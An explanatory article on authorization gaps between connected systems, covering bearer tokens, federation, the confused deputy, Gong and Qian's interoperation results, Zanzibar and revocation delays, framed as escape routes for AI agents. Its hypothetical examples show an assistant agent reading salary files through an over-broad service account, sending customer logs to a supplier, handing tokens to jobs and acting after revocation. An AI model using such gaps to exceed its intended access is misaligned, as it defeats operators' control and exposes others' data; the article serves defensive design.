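# Authorization gaps between connected systems as an escape route for AI agents

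## What is authorization, and where do the permissions of different systems meet?

Authorization is the decision whether an identified party may do a particular thing to a particular resource, for example whether a clerk may open a salary file or a backup program may delete last month's copies. A standalone computer system makes these decisions using its own list of users and its own rules, but few organisations run standalone systems. A company's servers, rented cloud computers, subscription services and business partners' systems often accept one another's users, so someone who signs in once can work in several of them.

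Each connected system keeps its own rules. Where those rules differ, an authorization gap can open, meaning that the two systems together allow an action that the people who wrote the rules for one of them meant to forbid. Companies now also give this kind of access to AI agents, programs in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through other software. An agent escapes when it acts outside the access its operator meant it to have, whether or not anyone intended harm. An escape need not involve a break-in, since the agent may hold a valid credential at every step.

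### Identities, permissions and tokens

Much of the vocabulary goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Authentication verifies the identity of whoever makes a request. Authorization determines what that party may do. The party is called a principal, meaning a person, program or agent to which a system can give permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder also treat the principal as the unit of accountability. In their example, an airline's reservation clerks can make and cancel bookings for passengers they can name, but only boarding staff can print the full passenger list. The airline keeps the list from the clerks so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. Clerks and boarding staff can prove their identities equally well and differ only in what they are authorized to do.

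Administrators rarely set permissions for each person separately. They define roles, which are named bundles of permissions ("boarding staff"), and assign people to them. Programs need permissions too, since a backup may run at three in the morning with nobody signed in. Administrators therefore create service accounts, which belong to a program instead of a person. Many people can work through one program, and so through one service account, and the server's records then show the account but not the person.

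After authentication, a principal usually carries a token, a digital credential that stands in for the password. OAuth is a protocol that gives a program access to someone's data without that person's password. The program obtains a grant from the owner of the data, exchanges the grant for a token at an authorization server, and presents the token to the server that holds the data. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies one kind of OAuth token, the bearer token, which works for whoever presents it, like a cloakroom ticket.

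A bearer token's scope lists the actions it permits, its audience is the one service that should accept it, and its expiry is when it stops working. Jones and Hardt advise a lifetime of an hour or less so that a leaked token does less damage. All three restrict token replay, the use of a genuine token by someone other than its rightful holder, but they don't prevent it. A thief can still use a stolen token at that service, for the permitted actions, until it expires.

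### One login across two organisations

Systems that share one authority for identities and permissions form a trust domain. In a federation, one trust domain accepts identities that another vouches for. The US standards agency NIST sets out the procedure in *Common Federation Requirements*, a chapter of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Richer and colleagues, 2025). Before anyone can log in, the two organisations need a trust agreement that permits them to connect and sets the terms. They also need each other's identifiers and cryptographic keys. An employee's login to an outside ticketing service then typically runs as follows.

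1. The employee opens the ticketing service, which sends the browser to the company's identity provider, the system that vouches for the company's accounts.
2. The identity provider authenticates the employee, for instance with a password and a security key.
3. The identity provider issues an assertion, a signed statement that gives the employee's identifier, the issuer, the audience and a period of validity.
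4. The ticketing service checks the signature against the provider's key, and checks that it is itself the audience and that the period has not run out.
5. The ticketing service matches the assertion to a local account and opens a session.

These steps don't determine what the employee may do once inside, and NIST places authorization outside the scope of the guidelines. The service accepts the employee's identity from the other system but sets their access rights itself, and it can record those rights in the local account.

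### An assistant with several connections

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant agent. An employee asks it to find out why last night's sales report failed and to get it running again. The agent reads log files on an in-house server, opens a ticket with the outside service that supplies the reporting software, and starts a new job in the company's cloud account. At each connection, one system acts on a decision another system has already made.

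| Connection | Credential | What the receiving side takes from elsewhere | What it decides itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee to assistant | Assertion from the company's identity provider | That this is the employee | Which tasks the assistant accepts |
| Assistant to file server | The assistant's service account | The account's group memberships, from the company directory; any check on the employee, from the assistant | Which files those groups may read |
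| Assistant to ticketing service | Bearer token for opening tickets | The employee's identity, from the company's identity provider | What the token's scope covers |
| Assistant to cloud account | Signed assertion, which the cloud exchanges for a temporary credential | Which program is asking, from the company's identity provider | Which role that program receives |
| Cloud account to new job | The job's own service account | That the job should run at all, from the assistant | What the job may reach |

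The file server receives a request from the assistant's account and cannot determine which employee the assistant is acting for. If the assistant does not check whether that employee may read the file, no other system will.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Two connected systems can differ on who the principal is, what a role or scope means, whether a permission is still valid, and who may hold the credential.

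Connected systems can disagree about identity even when they use federation, which exists to settle it. Identity providers assign identifiers independently, so two of them can give different people the same one. NIST therefore requires a service to take account of which provider issued an identifier when processing it. A service that broke this rule could give one company's employee the account of someone at another company who has the same identifier. A proxy between the identity provider and the service adds further confusion, because the assertion that reaches the service has to name the proxy as its issuer. In the running example, the company's managers would say that the employee read the log, but the file server's records would show that the assistant did.

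Even when two systems agree on who is making a request, they may define the same permission or role name differently. Scope values have no central registry, as Jones and Hardt note, and each authorization server defines its own. A scope called "manage tickets" might cover opening and closing tickets at one supplier and exporting every attachment at another. Similarly, the role "operator" in the company's directory may mean someone who can rerun reports. If an administrator maps it to a cloud role of the same name that can start any job, everyone with the directory role can start any job in the cloud account.

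Permissions also change, and a change in one system may not take effect in the other at the same time. In NIST's scheme, the local account at the accepting service has a separate life cycle from the account at the identity provider, and a session can last longer or shorter than the assertion that opened it. An employee who changes departments may immediately lose a role in the company directory but still have an open session at the ticketing service. How long that session stays open depends on how the two systems handle revocation, the withdrawal of a permission or credential before it expires.

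Permission can also depend on who holds the credential. NIST distinguishes bearer assertions, which can be presented without further proof, from holder-of-key assertions, which identify a key that the presenter must prove it possesses. Suppose the company obtained the ticketing token, which works like a bearer assertion, for the assistant alone, and the assistant passes it to the cloud job so that the job can report its own result. The ticketing service accepts the token because its audience and scope are correct and it has not expired. The service has no way to enforce the company's rule that only the assistant should hold it.

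Some of these disagreements come to light faster than others. If the accepting side is stricter than the company expected, the job fails, somebody complains and an administrator fixes the mismatch. If it is more permissive, everything works, so nobody has a reason to complain. Saltzer and Schroeder observed something similar in single systems. A mistake in a mechanism that grants access tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The mismatches that survive for years are therefore likely to be mostly permissive.

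### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles for protection mechanisms, which they offered as warnings rather than absolute rules. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This is mainly meant to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, because fewer programs could have misused the privilege.

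Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object, which depends on a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. Under this principle, designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check are suspect, because any change in authority must then reach every remembered result. A token is very nearly a remembered result passed between systems. For example, a company's identity provider runs a check at 9:00, and an outside service relies on the result at 9:50. Connected systems that work this way get a weaker form of complete mediation, in which token expiry limits how long a service can rely on an outdated result.

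The confused deputy is a different failure, in which someone who lacks the authority for an action causes a program to use its own authority to perform it. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recalls an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, kept statistics on its own use. To let it write the statistics file, the staff gave it permission to write any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

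Hardy finds it hard to say who was at fault. The code that wrote the output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when somebody added the licence. A list of forbidden file names would have needed an update for every new sensitive file. Hardy concludes that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the permissions of the user who started it, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given write. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but soon found programs that needed more than two sources.

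Hardy came to favour capabilities as the remedy. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that both identifies an object and authorizes its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file along with the request. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give, and the compiler's own capability would cover only the statistics file. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control systems and capability systems are fundamentally different.

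### Programs that choose their own steps

An AI agent can easily end up in the deputy's role. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, observe that the actor that chooses an action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. Suppose an agent's service account can read the whole file server because somebody in finance once needed that access. An employee with no right to the salary files asks the agent for a summary of pay in the sales department. The server sends the files because the agent's account is permitted to read them. Neither the employee nor the agent has to intend any harm, and the employee may not even know that the files are off limits.

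Better identification would help with part of this. NIST's draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks industry and government how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with limited human supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. NIST's *Back to the Future* argues that agents need a strong identity foundation. Giving the assistant its own identity would make the server's records more accurate, but it would not protect the salary files. As Surapani and colleagues point out, knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent may perform the action for this person and this task.

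A harder problem is that nobody knows in advance what the agent will do. In conventional connected software, the code fixes which programs call each other, so an administrator can in principle read it and grant the permissions those calls need. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, contrast this with agents, which choose their actions as they run, based on a goal and what they find along the way. Two routes to the same goal can need different permissions. For example, an agent preparing a report can process the records locally or use a hosted service, which would disclose them to another party. Least privilege is therefore hard to apply, because the smallest sufficient set of permissions depends on a plan that does not yet exist when the administrator grants them. The easy response is to grant enough permissions for any plausible plan.

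What an agent reads while working can also change its plan. A reply on the ticket might suggest rerunning the job with wider access to the company's data. Zhou and Zhang hold that such text may inform the agent's decisions without granting it any authority, but a service that receives only the resulting request has no way to determine where the idea came from. Agents may also hand parts of a task to other agents, which lengthens the delegation chain, the sequence of principals through which authority passes from a person to the agent that acts. A helper agent can keep working after the first agent has changed its plan, and a queued message can go out after someone has withdrawn its approval.

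Zhou and Zhang also stress that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next, so the right to read a document need not include the right to transmit it. The assistant in the example is allowed to read the log files and open tickets with the supplier. Suppose it decides that the quickest way to explain the fault is to attach the whole log, including customer names. The file server has approved a read and the ticketing service has approved a new ticket, but neither has a rule about sending the log's contents in a ticket.

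## Can two systems that are each secure be insecure when joined?

When the assistant attaches the log to a ticket, the file server and the ticketing service both apply their own rules correctly, but the customer names still reach the supplier. Computer scientists studied this kind of failure long before AI agents existed. In *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*, Gong and Qian (1993) asked when systems that are secure on their own stay secure once connected. Their article *Computational issues in secure interoperation* (1996) draws on that technical report.

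Their opening example is a corporation buying a research organisation. In the research organisation, Alice supervises a project and may read Bob's files, but Bob may not read Alice's. In the corporation, Charles is vice president for research, and Diana, a secretary, may read his files. After the merger, it seems natural to let Charles read Alice's project papers. If somebody also gives Bob access to Diana's filing cabinet, Bob can reach Alice's files through Diana and Charles.

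### Two principles for joining systems

Gong and Qian set two requirements for connecting systems. The principle of autonomy is that any access a system permits on its own must still be permitted after it is connected. The principle of security is that any access a system denies on its own must still be denied. Both principles cover indirect access, such as Bob's route to Alice's files. New access from one system to another is acceptable unless someone has explicitly forbidden it.

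Gong and Qian draw each system as a diagram. Each point is a user together with that user's file, and an arrow from one point to another means the first user may read the second user's file. The same diagram works for roles if an arrow means the first role can do everything the second can. A route of several arrows represents indirect access, and a link between systems is an arrow from a point in one to a point in another. The connection is secure if, for any two points in the same system, the joined diagram has a route from the first to the second exactly when that system's own diagram has one.

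### How a clerk becomes a manager

Suppose managers in system A have all the rights of clerks, and editors in system B have all the rights of viewers. The administrators are considering two links. One would let A's clerks act as editors in B, and the other would let B's viewers act as managers in A.

| Links in place | What a clerk in A can act as | What a viewer in B can act as | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
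| None | Clerk | Viewer | None |
| Clerk to editor | Clerk, editor, viewer | Viewer | None |
| Viewer to manager | Clerk | Viewer, manager, clerk | None |
| Both | All four roles | All four roles | A's and B's |

With both links in place, a clerk in A can act as an editor in B, an editor has the rights of a viewer, and a viewer can act as a manager in A. So the clerk gets a manager's rights, which A's own rules forbid. The same loop gives a viewer in B an editor's rights. Removing either link restores both systems' rules.

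An explicit ban may not close the route, because in Gong and Qian's model a ban works like a negative entry in an access list and stops only direct access. Even if a rule bars B's editors from acting as A's managers, an editor can still reach the manager role through the viewer role.

### Checking links is easy, choosing them is hard

A program can check a proposed set of links by finding every route in the joined diagram and in each separate system. It then reports any two points in one system that have a route between them only in the joined diagram. The work grows at most with the cube of the number of points. For a thousand roles, that is about a billion steps, which an ordinary computer can finish in seconds.

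If the check finds a violation, someone must choose which links to remove. Removing all of them is safe but leaves the systems unconnected. The clerk example shows that there may be no single best choice, since each link is acceptable without the other. A simple procedure is to start with no links, add them one at a time, and skip any that would cause a violation. None of the skipped links can be safely added to the result, but it may still be a poor choice, because a link accepted early can rule out two others.

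Finding the largest safe set is NP-complete. A proposed answer is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also quickly solve many other problems that have no known fast general method. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since 40 links have about a trillion subsets.

Gong and Qian prove this using the problem of removing every loop from a diagram by deleting the fewest arrows, which is known to be NP-complete. They replace each point with a system of two roles, where the senior role includes the junior one. Each arrow becomes a link from the junior role of one system to the senior role of another. Any loop then lets a junior role reach the senior role above it, as the clerk did. Making the systems safe by deleting the fewest links is therefore the same task as breaking all the loops by deleting the fewest arrows, so the problem is hard even when every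 system has only two roles. No fast method can guarantee an answer within a fixed number of links of the best one, unless all NP-complete problems have fast solutions.

"Largest" could mean keeping the most links or keeping the most access. In one of Gong and Qian's examples, deleting a single link keeps the most links, but keeping that link and deleting two others preserves more access because it allows more indirect routes. Maximising access is also NP-complete. There is a fast method for systems that rank everyone in a single line, as military classification levels do, if the links between them form no loops.

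If one central system connects to several others that have no links among themselves, the whole is secure exactly when each pair is, so a company at the centre can check each new partner separately. The same is true of any tree-shaped layout, but it can fail once connections form a ring. Suppose A's clerks can act as editors in B, B's editors can act as approvers in C, and C's approvers can act as managers in A. Each pair of systems has only one link and passes the check, yet a clerk in A can become a manager there. In the running example, the company sits at the centre, connected to the ticketing supplier and the cloud account. If the supplier gets its own access to the cloud account, the three form a ring and separate checks are no longer enough.

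### When the permissions themselves can change

Gong and Qian's check covers permissions as they stand at one moment, but in most systems permissions change as users create files, share them and add accounts. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether some sequence of permitted changes could give a user or program a right it did not have before. They called this the safety question.

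Harrison and colleagues model access rights as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and rights in the cells. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then enters or deletes rights, or creates or destroys users and objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give somebody else permission to read it. Since owners can share their own files, almost any useful system would count as unsafe if owners were included in the analysis. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend removing trusted users from the table before asking whether a system is safe.

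No algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. The proof builds a set of commands that imitates an arbitrary computer program. Each new user represents one cell of the program's memory, and that user's rights record the cell's contents. The commands carry out the program's steps. A particular right leaks exactly when the program reaches its final state, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether that will happen. The result also holds for one suitably chosen set of commands if the starting table can vary.

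The proof uses commands that make several changes at once and can create new users without limit. If each command makes only one change, the question becomes decidable, meaning some algorithm always answers it correctly, but Harrison and colleagues call such systems "not terribly realistic". The question is also decidable if no command can create anything, although the worst cases are then at least as hard as NP-complete problems. Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that the analysis of one-change commands had wrongly assumed that deletions could be ignored, and gave a corrected proof of the same complexity result. They also extended the undecidability result to the more practical question of whether a particular user can obtain a particular right to a particular object.

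Other models avoid the problem by limiting how rights can spread. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in the same year for which an algorithm can decide security in time proportional to the system's size. Minsky and Sandhu later used further models to explore when security can be decided.

An agent that can create helper agents and pass permissions to them has some of the abilities the undecidability proof relies on. If the platform caps the number of helpers, the question becomes decidable, but answering it may still take a long time.

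### Who speaks for whom

People who connect systems also need a precise way to express what a link means. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) develops a logic for this. A principal can be a person, a machine, a group, a role or a cryptographic key, and it "says" something when it makes a request or a statement. A speaks for B, written A ⇒ B, if A is at least as powerful as B. Anything A says then counts as said by B too, so a server that would grant a request from B must also grant the same request from A. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes a working system based on this relation.

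The relation is transitive, so if X speaks for Y and Y speaks for Z, then X speaks for Z. Abadi and colleagues found this convenient for groups, because a member of a subgroup automatically counts as a member of the larger group. In the clerk example, clerk ⇒ editor ⇒ viewer ⇒ manager, so clerk ⇒ manager. This can happen without anyone exceeding their authority. B's administrators can decide who speaks for B's editors, and A's administrators can decide who speaks for A's managers. Together, their decisions imply that clerks speak for managers, even though nobody decided that they should.

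"Speaks for" is often too strong for an assistant, because a server would have to treat everything the assistant requests as the employee's own request. The logic offers two narrower forms. "B quoting A" means that B reports a request from A, without proof that A has delegated anything. In the running example, the file server would receive this kind of request if the assistant only told it which employee had asked. "B for A" means that B acts on A's behalf with authority A has delegated. A server can assign permissions specifically to "B for A". For example, it could refuse to show a user's files to a workstation known to be malicious, even after the user has logged on there.

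How much a delegation permits depends on the access lists throughout the connected systems, not on the logic, and the people who write those lists rely on their own understanding of delegation. Abadi and colleagues conclude that the meaning of delegation is "a matter of policy or convention". They also note that two independent sites may use the same role differently, as with "operator" in the running example.

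### Restrictions lost in translation

Connected systems often describe permissions in different terms, so a restriction can be lost when a permission is translated from one system to the other. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send a particular summary to Alice, and the written policy correctly records both the summary and the recipient. The system then issues a credential that contains only a general permission to send mail. The mail service confirms that the credential is genuine and would accept a message to Bob. Checking the credential more carefully would not help, whatever its format, because it does not contain the restrictions.

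Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a formula, α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧. P is the policy the user approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) is everything those credentials and checks allow in practice, and α translates this into the policy's terms. ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy allows. The formula therefore requires the policy to allow everything the implementation allows. An implementation that allows a message to Bob violates this requirement, but one that wrongly blocks some messages to Alice does not, even though it hinders the work. In Gong and Qian's terms, the formula covers security but not autonomy.

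A program can check this requirement if the policy and the descriptions of what each tool does are in a sufficiently simple formal language, α omits nothing a tool call could affect, and the tool cannot act outside the checks. Keeping the descriptions accurate may be difficult. A tool can start forwarding data to an outside service while keeping the same name and accepting the same inputs, so its description can become wrong without any visible change.

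A restriction can also be lost when an agent splits up a task. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user authorizes the purchase of one item, and the agent delegates the job to two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but together they can buy two. A diagram of who can act as whom would not show this problem, because the user's restriction is on the total. Zhou and Zhang suggest a shared record in which an agent must reserve the item before buying it.

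### Adding agents to an existing policy

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes adding rules for agents on top of an existing policy without changing the rules for people. The method applies to policies that derive permissions from recorded relationships, such as "Alice is a viewer of this folder". An agent gets a permission only if all of the following hold.

- Some human has that permission under the original policy.
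- An unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that human to the agent.
- The agent has an active session in an area of the organisation, such as a department or project, that covers the resource.

Ibrahim and Li prove that the added rules neither give existing users new permissions nor take any away, as Gong and Qian's two principles require for those users. Ibrahim and Li also prove that an agent can obtain a permission only if all three conditions hold. In their example, Alice's planning agent delegates document reading to one helper and code changes to another. If a document contains a malicious instruction to publish the code, the instruction may influence the reading helper, but that helper has no permission to touch the code.

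The proofs depend on six assumptions about how the new rules are added. For example, agents must be a separate kind of principal from existing users, and the human permission from which a delegation starts must be no broader than the original permission. In tests on generated data, with up to 1,000 users in a model of Google Drive and 1,200 in a model of Slack, the median permission check took under 7 milliseconds. The average check took up to 2.2 times as long as without the agent rules.

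The second proof requires only a chain from some authorized human, who need not be the person the agent is currently working for. Suppose one assistant serves the whole company, with delegations from every employee and active sessions in every department. A delegation from somebody in finance would satisfy the conditions for the salary file, even while the assistant was working for an employee with no right to see it. The company would need an extra condition on the delegation, or a separate agent for each employee, to avoid this version of the confused deputy.

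The framework also assumes a single central trust domain. To cover GitHub and Google Drive together, Ibrahim and Li merge the two sets of rules by treating code repositories and document folders as the same kind of container. They leave a more rigorous way of combining policies to future work. The proofs start from the merged policy, so they cannot show whether merging lost a restriction.

### Do worst-case results matter in practice?

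An administrator may learn little about a company's particular systems from results about arbitrary ones, and Harrison and colleagues largely agree. They compare their result with one about formal grammars, the rules that define programming languages. No algorithm can determine for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but language designers can still prove that their own grammar is not. Harrison and colleagues think their result means only that people who verify operating systems must work on restricted or individual cases.

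The later work supports this. In the logic of Abadi and colleagues, the general theory of principals is undecidable, and even a fairly general form of the access decision takes exponential time. They then restricted how people could write access lists and got a simple algorithm that ran fast enough in a prototype. The difficulty of finding the largest safe set of links also matters less if a company will accept a smaller one.

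The objection is therefore a good answer to the claim that connected systems are too complex to check, but it does not apply to the clerk example, which needs only two systems with two roles each. Gong and Qian report that, in practice, even carefully chosen links can cause breaches that were not possible in any of the systems before they were linked. They give no figures, and Ibrahim and Li tested only generated data, so neither work shows how common such routes are in real configurations.

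A more practical obstacle is that perhaps no single organisation has the information the check needs. Gong and Qian assume that one administrator responsible for all the systems, or a committee of the people in charge of each system, chooses the links. A company that connects to an outside supplier may have neither. It may not know which roles the supplier uses internally or which other services the supplier has connected to, so it could miss a ring through them. Even a complete check covers only the permissions and links that existed when it ran, and the supplier can change its roles the next day without telling anyone.

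## How long does a withdrawn permission keep working?

When a company withdraws a permission, the change has to reach every computer that enforces the permission, and some of those computers may belong to a supplier. Each computer keeps applying the old rules until the change reaches it. This delay can cause trouble even inside one company whose services all use the same permission system.

### The new enemy problem

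Google runs such a system, called Zanzibar, for Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube and hundreds of other services. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019) describe in *Zanzibar* how it stores and checks access lists, which record who may do what to each object. They designed the system to prevent the "new enemy" problem, in which someone who has just lost access can see material added afterwards.

In one of the paper's examples, Alice removes Bob from a folder's access list. She then asks Charlie to move new documents into the folder, where they inherit its access list. Bob should never see these documents, but the two changes may reach a distant server in the wrong order. If Charlie's change arrives first, the server applies a list that still includes Bob, so he can read them.

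The same thing can happen inside a single document. Alice removes Bob from the document's access list, and Charlie then adds new text. A server that checks Bob's request against an old copy of the list will show him the new text.

Bob's access to the new material does more harm here than access to the old material, which Bob could already have read or copied. Charlie may have added the new material only because Bob was supposed to be gone.

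### How Zanzibar keeps changes in order

Zanzibar keeps copies of its access lists in more than 30 locations so that most checks can use a nearby copy. Using the latest data for every check would prevent both failures, but each check would then require long-distance communication, and a broken connection could block it.

Zanzibar instead stores the lists in Spanner, a Google database that timestamps every change. If one change led to another, the earlier one gets the lower timestamp, even if only a phone call from Alice to Charlie connected them. Each check uses a snapshot of the lists as they stood at one moment. In the folder example, a snapshot from before Charlie's move does not connect the new documents to the folder's list, so it gives Bob no access to them. A snapshot from after the move also includes Bob's removal.

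The document example requires a recent enough snapshot as well as correct order, because a snapshot from before the removal is in the right order but too old. Zanzibar therefore uses a consistency token called a zookie, which only encodes a time and, unlike an access token, grants no access.

1. Charlie saves the new text, and Google Drive asks Zanzibar whether Charlie may edit the document.
2. Zanzibar checks the latest lists and returns a zookie with the time of that check.
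3. Drive stores the zookie with the new text.
4. Bob tries to open the document, and Drive sends the zookie to Zanzibar with its request for a check.
5. Zanzibar uses any snapshot at least as recent as the zookie.

Alice removed Bob before Charlie saved the text, so T(removal) < T(zookie) ≤ T(snapshot). Every snapshot that Zanzibar may use therefore contains the removal, and Bob cannot see the new text.

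This guarantee is weaker than instant revocation. If nobody edits the document after the removal, its zookie stays the same, and Bob may still be able to open the old text for a short time. A service that needs the removal to apply immediately can use the zookie that Zanzibar returned when Alice changed the list.

Pang and colleagues report that Zanzibar held more than two trillion access-list entries and handled over ten million requests a second on more than 10,000 servers. During a week in December 2018, the median response time for checks with zookies more than ten seconds old peaked at about 3 milliseconds, and the 95th percentile peaked at about 11. About one check in a hundred used a zookie less than ten seconds old. For these, Zanzibar often had to contact another region, and the 95th percentile averaged 60 milliseconds. Availability stayed above 99.999% for three years, which is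 less than two minutes of global downtime per quarter.

Google can do this because it controls the services, the database and the clocks. The company in the running example and its ticketing supplier share none of these, so the supplier has no common timestamp for comparing its own records with a change in the company's directory.

### Strong, bounded and eventual consistency

A consistency model is a set of rules for how far copies of the same data may disagree. XDN, a University of Massachusetts system, runs copies of a service in several places. Under the strongest model it offers, according to its documentation, a read always reflects every write the system has already acknowledged. Under sequential consistency, a weaker model, all copies apply changes in the same order, but a read may be out of date. This model would prevent the folder failure but not the document failure.

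| Type of consistency | What a permission check can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | No change that the system acknowledged before the check | Long-distance communication, and refusals when a connection fails |
| Bounded staleness | Changes more recent than a set limit | Services must choose the limit or store tokens such as zookies |
| Eventual | Any recent change, with no fixed limit on the delay | Withdrawn permissions may keep working for an unknown time |

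Some systems let each service choose how much staleness to tolerate. SpiceDB is a permission database modelled on Zanzibar. Its developer, AuthZed, documents three options, which are full consistency, Zanzibar-style tokens and an adjustable window of tolerated staleness. AuthZed recommends full consistency for getting started but warns that it may not suit production use.

Cloud services often use eventual consistency because it keeps them fast and available. In 2014, Iskander, Trainor and colleagues warned in *Balancing Performance, Accuracy, and Precision for Secure Cloud Transactions* that cloud systems often copy authorization policies between sites the same way they copy ordinary data. A server can then make an unsafe decision by correctly applying an outdated policy.

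Google Cloud's permission system is built on Zanzibar, so the figures from Pang and colleagues give some idea of the delay at a large provider. A local copy can usually answer a check if the zookie is more than ten seconds old, which suggests that most changes reach the copies within about ten seconds. A withdrawal may take longer to take full effect for customers, because services built on Zanzibar can store earlier results or accept unexpired tokens.

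### Decisions built on several credentials

Some decisions depend on statements from more than one authority. Suppose the reporting supplier lets people download fault data only if the company confirms that they work there and a training body confirms that they hold a safety certificate. At 9:10 the supplier checks with the company that an applicant works there, and the company confirms it. The applicant leaves the company at 9:20 and receives the certificate at 9:30. The supplier checks the certificate at 9:35 and allows the download. Each credential was valid when the supplier checked it, but the applicant never met both conditions at once.

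*Safety and Consistency in Policy-Based Authorization Systems (Extended Version)* (Lee and Winslett, 2006) studies decisions of this kind. It shows that the most intuitive notion of consistency can fail to provide basic safety, and it proposes several stricter ones. The levels differ in when the credentials must be valid. Under incremental consistency, each credential must be valid only when the service receives it, so the download would go ahead. Internal consistency still lets a service use a credential that it knows has expired or that the issuer has revoked. Interval consistency, the strictest level, requires a period in which all the credentials were valid together, so the applicant would fail.

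A service can go further and recheck every credential after the request arrives. It also helps if the authority returns the current information instead of only reporting that the old credential is invalid. Suppose the rules admit both testers and developers, and an employee has just moved from testing to development. The employee should still get in, but the service would refuse them if the authority reported only that the tester credential is invalid.

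Lee and Winslett argue that the required level of consistency depends only on the security needs of the party making the decision, so other organisations have little incentive to join a complicated scheme for keeping everyone's records synchronised. Lee and Winslett's algorithms achieve the stricter levels with little overhead. Their later article, *Enforcing Safety and Consistency Constraints in Policy-Based Authorization Systems*, formally proves several of the algorithms' security and privacy properties.

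Both the credentials and the policy can change during a task. Iskander and colleagues compared four ways to check authorization when a database transaction uses several servers. A transaction is a group of operations that must all succeed or all have no effect.

- **Deferred:** All servers check at the end, just before the changes become final.
- **Punctual:** Each server checks when it handles its own step, and all of them check again at the end.
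- **Incremental punctual:** Each server checks at its own step and must use the same policy version as the servers before it. If a newer version turns up, the transaction stops.
- **Continuous:** If a newer version turns up, the earlier servers update their policies and repeat their checks.

Servers can agree on a policy version that is already out of date. Iskander and colleagues therefore distinguish view consistency, where all the servers in a transaction use the same version, from global consistency, where they all use the latest one. A coordinator can establish view consistency in at most two rounds by collecting each server's answer and version number, updating any server that is behind, and asking again. Global consistency can take more rounds if the policy keeps changing.

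In simulations, deferred and punctual checks added very little overhead but missed some inconsistencies. The incremental and continuous methods were more accurate, but they performed only moderately well and needed more complex code.

### Why a signed token outlives revocation

Many access tokens let a service decide whether to allow a request without looking anything up. Like login assertions, they contain signed statements that any service with the issuer's public key can check, even if the issuer is offline.

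The signature proves that the issuer made these statements and that nobody has altered them since, but not that they are still true. When the company withdraws a permission, the token and its signature stay the same, so a service that checks only the token will accept it until it expires. Auth0's *Revoke Tokens*, a documentation page from an identity provider, contrasts this with an ordinary website login, where the website keeps its own record of each session and can end the session by deleting the record. Auth0 advises issuing short-lived tokens and renewing them while the user remains active.

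Suppose the assistant calls the ticketing service four times a minute with a 60-minute token, and the company withdraws the assistant's permission at minute 10. The token works for another 50 minutes, which allows 200 more calls. An agent that makes r calls a minute can make up to r × L calls after a withdrawal if its tokens last L minutes.

| Method | Longest time a withdrawn permission works | Calls possible in that time | Requests to the issuer per hour |
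|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token | 60 minutes | 240 | 1 |
| 15-minute token | 15 minutes | 60 | 4 |
| 5-minute token | 5 minutes | 20 | 12 |
| Ask the issuer at every call | The time one call takes | Almost none | 240 |

An agent's call rate matters as much as its token's lifetime. An agent that makes ten calls a second could make 3,000 calls with a five-minute token after losing its permission. A lifetime that seems short for a person using a website may be long for an agent.

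Short-lived access tokens usually come with a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that the program exchanges at the issuer for each new access token. A design note for Kanidm, an open-source identity server, proposes 15-minute access tokens so that each application has to check in regularly. The issuer can refuse to renew a token if someone has revoked the session. The note also warns that a program might use the same refresh token several times to get extra tokens, which would make tokens harder to track and revoke.

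ArdurAI, a small software project, recommends in a draft specification that delegated authority last no more than five minutes by default, and that anyone who chooses a longer period document the reason. Either limit works only if the issuer has up-to-date information when it renews the token. An issuer that relies on an old copy of the company directory can renew a permission that the company has already withdrawn.

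### Asking the issuer and sending alerts

Token introspection is an OAuth procedure in which a service sends a token to its issuer to check whether the token is still active. The issuer replies yes or no and can include details such as the scope and expiry time. Some tokens are random strings with no readable contents, so a service must use introspection or something similar to interpret them. A service can read other tokens itself and use introspection to check whether they have been revoked.

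A service can store each reply for a short time to make fewer requests, but this brings back some of the delay. If the ticketing service stores replies for one minute, the assistant can make up to four calls after a withdrawal, which is still far fewer than 200.

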